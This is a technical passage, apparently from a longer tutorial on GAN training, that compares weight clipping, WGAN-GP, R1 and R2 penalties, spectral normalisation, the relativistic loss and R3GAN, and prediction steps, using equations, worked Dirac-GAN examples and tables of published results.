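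"Wasserstein GAN" tests stability by comparing WGAN with a classic GAN on three generators. Both worked with a standard convolutional design. The second generator had no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics of the current batch, and used the same number of filters in every layer. With this generator, the classic GAN failed to learn, but WGAN still produced samples. With a plain four-layer network, the classic GAN suffered considerable mode collapse. WGAN's samples were more varied, though worse than those from a convolutional generator. The paper reports no mode collapse in any WGAN run.

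These results were promising, but they came from one dataset, and Arjovsky and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. They also warned that the unknown factor $K$ depends on the critic's design, so losses from different critics aren't comparable. They argued that the two networks no longer need careful balancing and that modes can't collapse, but this depends on training the critic to its optimum, which five steps don't guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists what the Wasserstein objective leaves unsolved: the problem still isn't convex, mode collapse remains possible, and a neural critic may not find the best function.

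Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A high clipping limit makes the critic harder to train to its optimum because the weights take a long time to reach the limit, while a low one can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers or without batch normalisation. They tried variants such as projecting the weights onto a sphere, but found little difference and kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well. They encouraged other researchers to improve on it.

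### Why clipped critics are too simple

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, including Arjovsky, addressed this problem within months in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). They proved that the best critic for the Wasserstein distance has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data, provided the two don't coincide. A good critic can therefore have a complicated shape, as long as it is equally steep throughout.

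Gulrajani and colleagues trained critics without batch normalisation to their optimum on several toy datasets, with the generated distribution fixed at the real data plus random noise. The clipped critics learned functions much simpler than the optimal one and missed the finer structure of the data. In a clipped critic whose weights they examined, the values had piled up at the two ends of the permitted range.

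The last layer of a critic shows why the weights go there. It computes a weighted sum of features, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ih_i(x)$, so the critic's objective is

$$\sum_i w_i\,d_i,\qquad d_i=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[h_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[h_i]$$

If each $w_i$ must lie between $-c$ and $c$, the best choice is $c$ wherever $d_i$ is positive and $-c$ wherever it is negative. So a feature that barely separates real from generated data gets a weight of the same size as one that separates them well. Earlier layers don't follow this rule exactly, but training tends to push their weights toward the limits too, because larger weights generally widen the gap between the scores.

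Weight clipping can also make gradients explode or vanish in deep critics. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 12-layer generators and critics on the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional spiral of points, with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At every limit, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer as it passed back through the critic.

Depth makes the critic sensitive to the limit $c$, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each layer has $n=512$ units, that every weight is randomly $c$ or $-c$, and that the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, blocks half the units. Each layer then multiplies the length of a typical gradient by about $c\sqrt{n/2}$, or $16c$.

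| Clipping limit | Factor per layer | Factor over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | about 280 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | about $3\times10^{-10}$ |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | about $3\times10^{-22}$ |

A tenfold change in the clipping limit changes the gradient's size by a factor of $10^{12}$. For this width, the gradient keeps its size only near $c=0.06$, and a wider layer would need a lower limit. Real networks will differ from these figures because trained weights don't have random signs, but the figures explain why the limit needs careful tuning for each architecture.

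Clipping also guarantees only a very loose bound on the critic's slope. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) gives a bound of $\sqrt{mn}\,c$ for a layer with an $m\times n$ weight matrix, and the bounds of successive layers multiply. For a $512\times512$ matrix and $c=0.01$, the bound is 5.12 per layer, 32 times the typical factor in the table. The critic's actual slope may therefore be far below the bound, and choosing $c$ does not set it directly.

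Gulrajani and colleagues did not claim that these defects always occur or that they are the only ones. Batch normalisation in the critic reduces the problems, and Arjovsky and colleagues had used it throughout, but very deep clipped critics often failed to converge even with it. Limiting the norm of the weights or penalising their size caused similar problems, so the hard cut-off is not the only cause.

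"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" isolates the effect of weight clipping in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The experiment kept the Wasserstein objective, RMSProp and the learning rate, but replaced clipping with a penalty on the gradient of the critic with respect to its input. Training was faster and reached a higher Inception score. Since the objective was the same, clipping must have been limiting the original WGAN.

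### Whether a clipped critic measures the distance

In *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019) compared clipped critics' estimates with distances computed with a standard transport solver. They used sets of 512 images and trained each critic for 500 steps with the original optimizer and learning rate. The clipped critic's estimate was 2.03 on MNIST, where the true distance was 12.65, and 4.00 on CIFAR-10, where the true distance was 24.78.

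These low values alone prove little, because clipping gives the distance only up to an unknown factor $K$. The estimates' dependence on batch size is more damaging. They fell to 1.08 and 2.34 when the critics trained on batches of 64 images instead of 512, although the data, network and clipping limit were the same. Slow training is part of the reason, since clipped critics on CIFAR-10 had not fully converged even after 15,000 steps. In a WGAN, however, the critic's task is easier than starting from scratch, because each set of five steps begins with a critic already adapted to almost the same generator.

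Mallasto and colleagues then trained generators on photographs of faces. After 50,000 generator steps, the clipped WGAN had produced nothing meaningful. Measuring the distance accurately didn't produce good images either. The c-transform computes the critic's scores on one batch from its scores on the other and the distances between the images, and needs no Lipschitz constraint. It estimated the MNIST distance almost exactly, at 12.64, but its faces were blurry, like averages of many faces.

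Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, argued that the distance itself is at fault. It compares images pixel by pixel, so a blurred average can be closer to many photographs than any sharp photograph is. They showed that a batch of such averages, taken as the centres of clusters in the data, is closer to the dataset than a typical batch of real images. A generator that accurately minimised the distance between batches would therefore learn to produce blurred images.

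This objection is weaker against the distance between whole distributions, which is still zero only for a perfect generator. But that distance is impractical to estimate accurately. For simple bell-shaped data in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that estimating it with an error of 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. They conclude that Wasserstein GANs succeed because the Lipschitz constraint regularises the critic, and that the constraint also helps GANs with other losses. On this view, the parallel-lines argument is mathematically correct but doesn't explain the quality of the images.

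### The clipped Dirac-GAN

A WGAN may not converge even if its Lipschitz constraint is enforced perfectly, as Mescheder and colleagues proved in 2018 using the Dirac-GAN. In this game, the Wasserstein loss is $\psi\theta$, where $\theta$ is the generator's output, which should be 0, and $\psi$ is the critic's slope. Because $\psi$ is the slope, clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 enforces the constraint exactly. The critic here raises its score on generated samples, the reverse of the dual formula above, so the best critic has $\psi=1$ when $\theta$ is positive and $\psi=-1$ when it is negative. This makes the loss $|\theta|$, the true Wasserstein distance.

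The table shows a run that starts at $\theta=1$ and $\psi=0$ and uses plain gradient steps of size 0.1. In each round, the critic takes five steps, each adding $0.1\,\theta$ to $\psi$, and the generator then subtracts $0.1\,\psi$ from $\theta$.

| Round | $\psi$ after the critic's steps | $\theta$ after the generator's step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1 (clipped) | 0.75 |
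| 10 | 1 (clipped) | 0.05 |
| 11 | 1 (clipped) | −0.05 |
| 12 | 0.98 | −0.15 |
| 18 | 0.01 | −0.44 |
| 25 | −1.00 | 0.05 |

From round 3 to round 11, the critic is at its optimum and the generator moves steadily towards the data, as the theory predicts. In round 11 the generator steps past zero. The optimal critic is now $\psi=-1$, but the actual critic is still at 1, and its gradient is only $\theta=-0.05$. At that gradient it would need about 400 steps to reach −1, but it takes only five before the generator moves again. The generator therefore keeps moving away from the data, and $\theta$ reaches −0.44 by the time the critic changes sign. The same thing then happens on the other side, and $\theta$ swings between about −0.45 and 0.45 for the rest of training.

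The proof uses the fact that clipping has no effect near the equilibrium. If training converged, $\psi$ would eventually stay strictly between −1 and 1, and clipping would no longer change any update. The game would then be the plain bilinear game, in which simultaneous steps spiral outwards and alternating steps circle at best, which contradicts the assumption of convergence. Clipping limits the critic's slope but does not damp these oscillations, and neither does the Wasserstein loss.

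Taking more critic steps per generator step makes the oscillation smaller. For small step sizes, a run that has hit the clipping limit settles into an orbit in which $\theta$ reaches about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of critic steps per generator step. This amplitude is 0.45 for five steps and 0.1 for a hundred, and lowering the learning rate shared by both players doesn't reduce it. No fixed number of critic steps ends the oscillation, because the critic's gradient fades as $\theta$ approaches zero, and the number of steps the critic needs to reverse direction grows without bound.

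If the critic were kept exactly at its optimum, the generator would always move towards zero, and a suitably decaying step size would bring it there. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that a much faster learning rate for the critic might have the same effect in a WGAN. Their result shows that the Wasserstein loss doesn't guarantee convergence in general, but it concerns a game with two parameters, so it doesn't show that large WGANs must oscillate.

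### Clipping in 2025 and 2026

Recent applications of the Wasserstein objective mostly replace weight clipping with a penalty on the critic's input gradient. *CANMentor* (2026) does so to train a generator for detecting intrusions in vehicle networks, and *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses an R1 penalty. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) rejects clipping on the grounds that it often causes optimisation problems. In particle physics, *Reweighting Adversarial Networks for Unbinned Unfolding* (2026) keeps RMSProp and updates the critic three times for every two generator updates, but also uses a gradient penalty.

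Clipping is still in use. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes its WGAN as clipping the critic's weights, though it also mentions a gradient penalty. Outside GANs, *Weight-Space Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* clips weights between time steps on some problems, because limiting the outputs alone didn't stop the predictions from diverging. Clipping's main attraction is that it takes little computation. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, calls it computationally efficient while repeating the criticism of its gradients and lost capacity, and Mallasto and colleagues describe the extra computation for a gradient penalty as substantial.

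## Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation

Weight clipping limits a critic's slope only indirectly, through the size of its weights. Later methods control the slope more directly. WGAN-GP and spectral normalisation keep the discriminator's slope from growing too large. Instance noise and the R1 and R2 penalties push the slope towards zero once the generator matches the data, which damps the oscillation around the solution.

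### WGAN-GP

A differentiable function satisfies the Lipschitz constraint exactly when its gradient with respect to its input has length 1 or less everywhere. Nobody can check this for every possible image, so Gulrajani and colleagues penalised the gradient at sampled points. In their method, WGAN-GP, the critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)\tilde x$$

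where $x$ is a real sample, $\tilde x$ is a generated one, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so that $\hat x$ lies somewhere on the straight line between them. With $\lambda=10$, the value in all their experiments, a slope of 3 costs 40, a slope of 1 costs nothing and a slope of 0 costs 10.

The gradient penalty also discourages slopes below 1, which the Lipschitz constraint allows. Gulrajani and colleagues justified this by showing that the best critic has a slope of 1 along the lines joining each generated point to its real counterpart. In early trials, this version did slightly better than one that penalised only slopes above 1.

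WGAN-GP enforces the constraint only approximately. It pairs real and generated samples at random, so most of the lines between them don't join true counterparts. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* adds that in practice the penalty controls the slope only at the sampled points. The penalty also rules out batch normalisation in the critic, because it treats each input separately, while batch normalisation makes each score depend on the whole batch. Gulrajani and colleagues recommended layer normalisation instead, which rescales each example on its own.

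### The trial of 200 architectures

To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues randomly sampled 200 variants of a standard convolutional GAN, varying the depth (4, 8, 12 or 20 layers), width, activation function and use of normalisation in the generator and discriminator. They trained each variant on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images, once as a standard GAN and once as a WGAN-GP, and counted a run as successful if its inception score exceeded a threshold.

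| Inception score above | Only standard GAN | Only WGAN-GP | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 192 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

At a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP succeeded with 189 architectures and the standard GAN with 42. The threshold is moderate, since the paper's usual convolutional GAN scored 7.24. On photographs of bedrooms, WGAN-GP was also the only one of four methods that, with one set of hyperparameters, trained every architecture tested, including one whose generator and critic each had 101 layers.

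Gulrajani and colleagues warned that they had chosen the set of variants to demonstrate where their method succeeds, so 189 out of 200 isn't a general success rate. The comparison also changed the loss along with the penalty and, in critics that used batch normalisation, replaced it with layer normalisation. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) tested the same penalty with both losses on CIFAR-10. The FID was 37.7 with the classic GAN loss and 40.2 with the Wasserstein loss, so the penalty doesn't need the Wasserstein loss to be useful.

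### Why WGAN-GP fails on the Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues proved that WGAN-GP, like the clipped version, doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN if the learning rate and the number of critic steps per generator step are fixed. With $\theta$ as the generator's output and $\psi$ as the critic's slope, the penalty becomes $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$, and in continuous time the players move according to

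$$\dot\theta=-\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=\theta-\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\psi)\,(|\psi|-1)$$

The generator stops moving only when the critic's slope $\psi$ is zero, but the penalty has a local maximum there. Near the solution, each step of size $h$ changes $\psi$ by about $h\gamma$, however close the two players get, so training can't converge.

The critic also reverses its slope too late. Suppose $\psi$ is close to 1 when the generator passes the data and $\theta$ becomes negative. The slope should now switch to −1, but it has to pass through zero to get there, and the penalty pushes against this. With $\gamma=1$, the generator ends up swinging between about −1.4 and 1.4. The default $\lambda=10$ corresponds to $\gamma=20$, and a run that starts from $\theta=\psi=1$ drifts past the data towards $\theta=-20$, where the loss balances the penalty.

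WGAN-GP does much better on images than this example suggests, and Mescheder and colleagues did not settle why. One possible explanation is that in more than one dimension, a critic can reverse its gradient by rotating it, keeping the norm at 1, whereas in one dimension the gradient must pass through zero to change sign.

### Instance noise

Instance noise is Gaussian noise added to both real and generated samples before the discriminator sees them. Researchers introduced it in 2016 to make the two distributions always overlap, which keeps the divergence between them well defined. Mescheder and colleagues showed that it also affects the training dynamics. In the Dirac-GAN with the classic loss, adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has the same effect as spreading the data by that amount. Any amount of noise makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative, so training converges locally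 if the learning rate is small enough. The rotation disappears at $\sigma^2=2$, where both eigenvalues equal $-\tfrac12$.

Instance noise damps training through the noisy samples on either side of the data. If the discriminator still has a nonzero slope after the generator has matched the data, it misclassifies some of these samples, and its loss pushes the slope back to zero. The Wasserstein loss is defined by a function $f$ with $f''(0)=0$, so the errors on the two sides cancel and instance noise provides no damping. Strong noise also prevents the discriminator from detecting fine detail.

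A penalty can reproduce the damping without the noise. For small $\sigma$, averaging the discriminator's loss on a real sample $x$ over the noise gives approximately

$$f(-D(x))+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[f''(-D(x))\,\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2-f'(-D(x))\,\Delta D(x)\Big]$$

where $\Delta D$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $D$. Generated samples contribute a similar expression, but with the opposite sign on the last term. Near the equilibrium the last terms cancel, and what remains is a cost on the squared gradient. Roth and colleagues derived a penalty of this kind in 2017, with additional weights on the samples.

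### The R1 and R2 penalties

Mescheder and colleagues dropped those weights and defined two simpler penalties, which the discriminator pays in addition to its usual loss:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2\big],\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2\big]$$

Both penalties are zero-centred, meaning that they are lowest when the norm of the discriminator's input gradient is 0, whereas WGAN-GP's penalty is lowest when it is 1. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains the choice of zero by noting that the generator's update passes through this gradient, so a generator that already matches the data stays still if the gradient is zero on real data.

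In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so both penalties reduce to $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. This adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's motion. At the solution, the Jacobian of the gradient vector field is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&-\gamma\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda(\lambda+\gamma)+f'(0)^2=0$, so

$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

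Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for every positive $\gamma$. With the classic loss, $f'(0)=\tfrac12$ and the rotation vanishes at $\gamma=1$. The table shows how simultaneous steps behave near the solution.

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Best step size | Steps to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | none | never |
| 0.1 | $-0.05\pm0.50i$ | 0.2 | about 460 |
| 0.5 | $-0.25\pm0.43i$ | 1 | 16 |
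| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | $-0.13$ and $-1.87$ | 1 | 16 |
| 10 | $-0.03$ and $-9.97$ | 0.2 | about 460 |

A penalty that is too strong slows training as much as one that is too weak. At $\gamma=10$ the discriminator's slope is always close to zero, so the generator gets almost no signal. Unlike instance noise, the penalty also works with the Wasserstein loss, where $f'(0)=1$ and the rotation vanishes at $\gamma=2$. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* combines the Wasserstein loss with R1 at $\gamma=10$ and gives local convergence as a reason.

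### The local convergence theorem

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result from the Dirac-GAN to general GANs with either penalty. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the equilibrium discriminator scores 0 on the data and in a small neighbourhood around them.
- The loss satisfies $f'(0)\neq0$ and $f''(0)<0$, as the classic loss does. A separate proof covers the Wasserstein loss.
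- Near the equilibrium, the equally good settings of each network form a smooth surface in parameter space. Moving the discriminator off its surface changes its scores or slopes on the data, and the discriminator can detect any move of the generator off its own surface.

If training starts close enough to such an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, both simultaneous and alternating steps converge to these surfaces at least exponentially fast.

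The proof follows Nagarajan and Kolter's, in which all the friction acts on the discriminator through a matrix $Q$. The penalty replaces $Q$ with

$$Q+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x[AA^\top],\qquad A=\nabla_\psi\nabla_xD_\psi(x)$$

where $A$ measures how much each discriminator parameter changes the slope of the score at $x$. The original term damps changes to the discriminator's scores on the data, and the new one damps changes to its slopes there. This removes the assumption that every nearby generator covers exactly the same region as the data, so the theorem applies to data on a thin surface. If every photograph has a black border, for example, a discriminator whose score depends on the border's brightness now pays for that slope, although it gains nothing from it on real images.

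In 2018 experiments on two-dimensional data, R1 and R2 came only slightly closer to the true distribution than WGAN-GP or no penalty when each method used the best of several settings. The benefit was clearer on images, where R1 gave stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues limited the slope through the discriminator's weights, without a penalty. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch its input by at most $\sigma(W)$, the largest singular value of $W$. Common activation functions such as ReLU don't stretch their inputs at all, so the slope of the whole network satisfies

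$$\|D\|_L\le\sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_{L+1})$$

Spectral normalisation divides each $W$ by $\sigma(W)$, which brings every factor, and so the bound, to 1.

Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimated the largest one by power iteration:

1. For each layer, keep a vector $u$, which starts out random.
2. Set $v$ to $W^\top u$, rescaled to length 1.
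3. Set $u$ to $Wv$, rescaled to length 1.
4. Take $u^\top Wv$ as the estimate of $\sigma(W)$, and use $W$ divided by this number in the discriminator.
5. Update the underlying weights by a gradient step and return to step 2 with the same $u$.

Each round stretches $u$ most in the direction of the largest singular value. If $W$ has singular values 3 and 1 and $u$ starts halfway between their directions, the estimate of the larger value is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. Since the weights change little between training steps, one round per step was enough to keep the true norms in the paper's discriminator mostly between 1 and 1.05.

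For convolutional layers, the bound on the slope holds only up to a constant, as with weight clipping, because Miyato and colleagues flattened each layer's filters into a matrix. The largest singular value of that matrix differs from that of the convolution by a factor that depends on the layer's design.

Spectral normalisation restricts the discriminator less than weight clipping does. A matrix with clipped weights can stretch an input most when it responds to a single direction, so training tends to discard the other features. Weight normalisation, which fixes the length of each row of the matrix, has the same bias. Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value, so using a second feature doesn't weaken the response to the first. In the discriminators trained for *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, most layers with clipping or weight normalisation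 had a few dominant singular values, whereas those with spectral normalisation had a broader spread.

The table gives their 2018 results on CIFAR-10 with one convolutional design, using the best optimiser setting for each method.

| Method | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Classic loss, weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| Wasserstein loss, gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Classic loss, gradient penalty | 6.93 | 37.7 |
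| Classic loss, spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 |
| Hinge loss, spectral normalisation | 7.58 | 25.5 |

The hinge loss ignores samples that the discriminator already classifies correctly by a wide margin. With the classic loss, a rival method that pushes all singular values towards 1 did as well as spectral normalisation, with an FID of 29.0. Spectral normalisation also worked at high learning rates and with strong momentum, settings at which WGAN-GP failed to train good GANs. Miyato and colleagues suggest that WGAN-GP's penalty is less steady because it depends on the generator's current samples. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, GANs without normalisation collapsed at the beginning of training, while those with spectral normalisation kept improving.

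Spectral normalisation caps the discriminator's slope but doesn't push it to zero at the solution, so it lacks the damping that the R1 and R2 penalties provide. In the Dirac-GAN it fails to converge, because dividing the single weight $\psi$ by its own size leaves a slope of exactly 1 or −1, which keeps the generator moving. A network with several layers can have a smaller slope, since the directions that its layers stretch most needn't line up. Even so, 2019 work on spectral regularisation reported mode collapse in GANs that used spectral normalisation. Miyato and colleagues noted that their method could be combined with a gradient penalty.

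### The relativistic loss

The four methods above leave the comparison between real and generated samples as it was, but Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) changed it in *The relativistic discriminator*. In a classic GAN, the discriminator scores each sample separately, and the generator tries only to make its own samples look more real. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the generator should also make real samples look less real, because half of every batch is fake. If all samples look equally convincing, each should have a probability of one half of being real.

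The relativistic loss achieves this by scoring samples in pairs:

$$L(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[f\big(D_\psi(G_\theta(z))-D_\psi(x)\big)\big]$$

The discriminator raises its score on generated samples and lowers it on real ones, as in the general loss used earlier. With the classic $f$, the loss depends on the probability that the discriminator ranks a real and a generated sample correctly.

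The pairing also means that the real and generated samples in a pair always have equal weight in the discriminator's gradient. With the classic loss, a real sample that the discriminator already recognises with certainty contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so training can come to depend entirely on the generated samples.

Jolicoeur-Martineau reported in 2018 that relativistic GANs were significantly more stable than ordinary GANs, but *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) found them generally less stable to train than Wasserstein GANs. Without additional regularisation, their FID on handwritten digits averaged 102 over five random starts, with a standard deviation of 184. On CIFAR-10 it varied less, at 21.0 ± 1.7.

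The Dirac-GAN shows why the relativistic loss can't guarantee stability by itself. The discriminator scores the real sample, 0, as 0, so the relativistic loss is $f(\psi\theta)$. This differs from the ordinary Dirac-GAN's loss only by a constant, so the players circle in exactly the same way.

### R3GAN and its proof

Huang and colleagues therefore combined the relativistic loss with both R1 and R2 in their 2025 model, R3GAN. They expected the loss to prevent mode collapse and the penalties to prevent oscillation.

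With the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if they end up in the same place. Huang and colleagues argue that the relativistic loss discourages this mode collapse because it compares each generated sample with a particular real one, which in effect keeps a boundary near every real sample. They cite a 2020 result that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind and the relativistic loss has none. That result describes the shape of the loss and doesn't show that gradient steps reach a good minimum.

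For the dynamics, they adapted the 2018 theorem. Only differences between scores matter in the relativistic loss, so the equilibrium discriminator may give the data any constant score instead of 0. The friction from the loss itself becomes

$$Q=|f''(0)|\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[(\nabla_\psi D(x)-\nabla_\psi D(y))(\nabla_\psi D(x)-\nabla_\psi D(y))^\top\big]$$

with $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from the data, and each penalty adds the same term as before. Every eigenvalue that matters again has a negative real part, so training with R1, R2 or both converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

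### Where the local theorem stops

The StackedMNIST experiment tested these guarantees from a random start. R1 alone meets the conditions of both theorems, yet training succeeded only with R1 and R2 together. Huang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 for the relativistic loss with R1 alone, but training still failed. With both penalties, the relativistic loss covered more kinds of image than the classic loss and produced them in more even proportions, with a divergence from the true frequencies of 0.08 compared with 0.93.

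This doesn't contradict the theorems, because early in training the networks are far from equilibrium. Generated samples then lie in different places from real ones, and a penalty on real samples does little to limit the discriminator's slope elsewhere. In every diverging run, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded, and R2 penalises that gradient directly. At equilibrium, where the two distributions match, R1 and R2 have the same effect, so a local analysis can't show why training needs both.

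R1 alone is sometimes enough. The StyleGAN series of image generators used it for years, and a simplified StyleGAN2 with R1 trained stably in Huang and colleagues' own experiments on faces. Whether it is enough depends on the data and the networks, and local theory can't predict this.

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) identified a related weakness. A discriminator can have zero gradient at every training sample and still change steeply between two of them. If its outputs for a real and a generated sample differ by at least 0.1 and the samples are 0.001 apart, its slope must reach at least 100 somewhere between them. Neither R1 nor R2 measures the slope there.

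Thanh-Tung and colleagues proposed a zero-centred penalty on points along the line between real and generated samples:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|^2\big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon x+(1-\epsilon)\tilde x$$

Another zero-centred gradient penalty combines R1's target of zero with WGAN-GP's sampling points, which lie between real and generated samples. On handwritten digits with five discriminator steps per generator step, it was the only version tested that learned anything, and it produced recognisable digits after 1,000 iterations. In an ImageNet test, it had consistently higher inception scores than a zero-centred penalty on the samples alone, and both did much better than WGAN-GP. R3GAN's success suggests that R1 and R2 together often suffice in practice, even though they don't penalise gradients between real and generated samples.

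### How much of R3GAN's gain comes from its loss

On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels (FFHQ-256), R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for a StyleGAN2 network of similar size. This improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the networks and training schedule also changed. In a separate series of experiments, Huang and colleagues changed StyleGAN2 one stage at a time and trained each version on five million real images.

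| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| plus relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| plus updated network design | 9.95 |
| plus wider, restructured layers | 7.05 |

The loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after the special features were removed. Huang and colleagues argue that its stability made the larger gains from the new networks possible. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the new networks with the old loss on faces. They also don't report how much results varied between runs, because each run took days or weeks. Other researchers have since adopted the design. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, applies it to images of embryos.

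### The costs of restraint

Spectral normalisation adds little computation. In the 2018 comparison on CIFAR-10, it took 10–20% longer than weight normalisation and was much faster than WGAN-GP. A gradient penalty requires more computation because the discriminator's update needs a second derivative. Training must first compute the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, then how each weight affects that gradient, while keeping the intermediate results of the first calculation in memory. Gulrajani and colleagues found that WGAN-GP converged more slowly in real time than a standard convolutional GAN, although its score was steadier at the end.

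StyleGAN2 saves computation by applying its penalty only on some steps. When Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 once every eight batches, FID became slightly worse on faces and CIFAR-10, and training failed to converge on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional datasets. Applying the penalty less often may therefore seem harmless on the usual benchmarks but still remove the stability it is meant to provide.

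For very large models, *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) approximates both penalties to avoid the second derivative. *AgentGarten* (2026) calculates the penalties exactly with less computation. Its discriminator is a small trainable head on a frozen pretrained network, so only the head needs the second derivative.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the relativistic loss unchanged, so the scores can drift without limit. *Adversarial Flow Models* adds a weak penalty to keep them near zero.

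Penalties can also reduce image quality, as R1 did in BigGAN. Thanh-Tung and colleagues describe the strength of their penalty as a trade-off. A weak penalty lets the discriminator memorise its training samples, and an infinitely strong one would leave it unable to tell real samples from generated ones.

R3GAN handles this trade-off by starting with a strong penalty, when the two distributions are far apart, and then reducing it to a tenth of its initial strength. The right strength also varies widely between datasets. Huang and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and from 150 to 15 on FFHQ-256, so the penalty for the face images was 3,000 times as strong.

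## Extra update steps that anticipate the opponent: prediction and unrolling

Gradient penalties add damping by changing the discriminator's loss. Prediction and unrolling add it by changing the update rule, so that one player updates against the parameters its opponent is about to reach. That player is usually the discriminator in the prediction method and the generator in an unrolled GAN.

### The prediction step

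In 2017 Yadav and colleagues added one line to alternating descent-ascent:

$$\begin{aligned}u_{k+1}&=u_k-\alpha\nabla_uL(u_k,v_k)\\ \bar u&=2u_{k+1}-u_k\\ v_{k+1}&=v_k+\beta\nabla_vL(\bar u,v_k)\end{aligned}$$

The first line is an ordinary descent step. The second predicts where $u$ will be if it repeats that step, and the third computes the ascent step against that point. The next round starts from $u_{k+1}$, so the prediction affects only $v$. In a GAN, $u$ is normally the generator, so the discriminator trains on samples from a generator one step ahead of the current one. *Prediction GAN*, the code that Yadav and colleagues released, repeats the generator's last Adam step before the discriminator's update and restores the weights afterwards, which requires no extra gradient.

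Yadav and colleagues attribute the benefit of prediction to the balance between the players. After a large minimising move, the predicted point lies further down the loss surface, so the maximising player responds with a stronger step. Jin and colleagues' example, $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, provides a check because its path leaves the origin if $y$ responds too slowly. With a step size of 0.1 for $x$, alternating steps converge only if the step size for $y$ is above about 0.083. Prediction lowers this threshold to about 0.041. With a step size of 0.01 for $x$, prediction lowers the threshold only from 0.0098 to 0.0087, so it helps much less when the steps are small.

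### Where the damping comes from

On the bilinear game $xy$, with both step sizes equal to $h$, the predicted point is $\bar x=x-2hy$. One round multiplies the parameters by

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-h\\h&1-2h^2\end{pmatrix}$$

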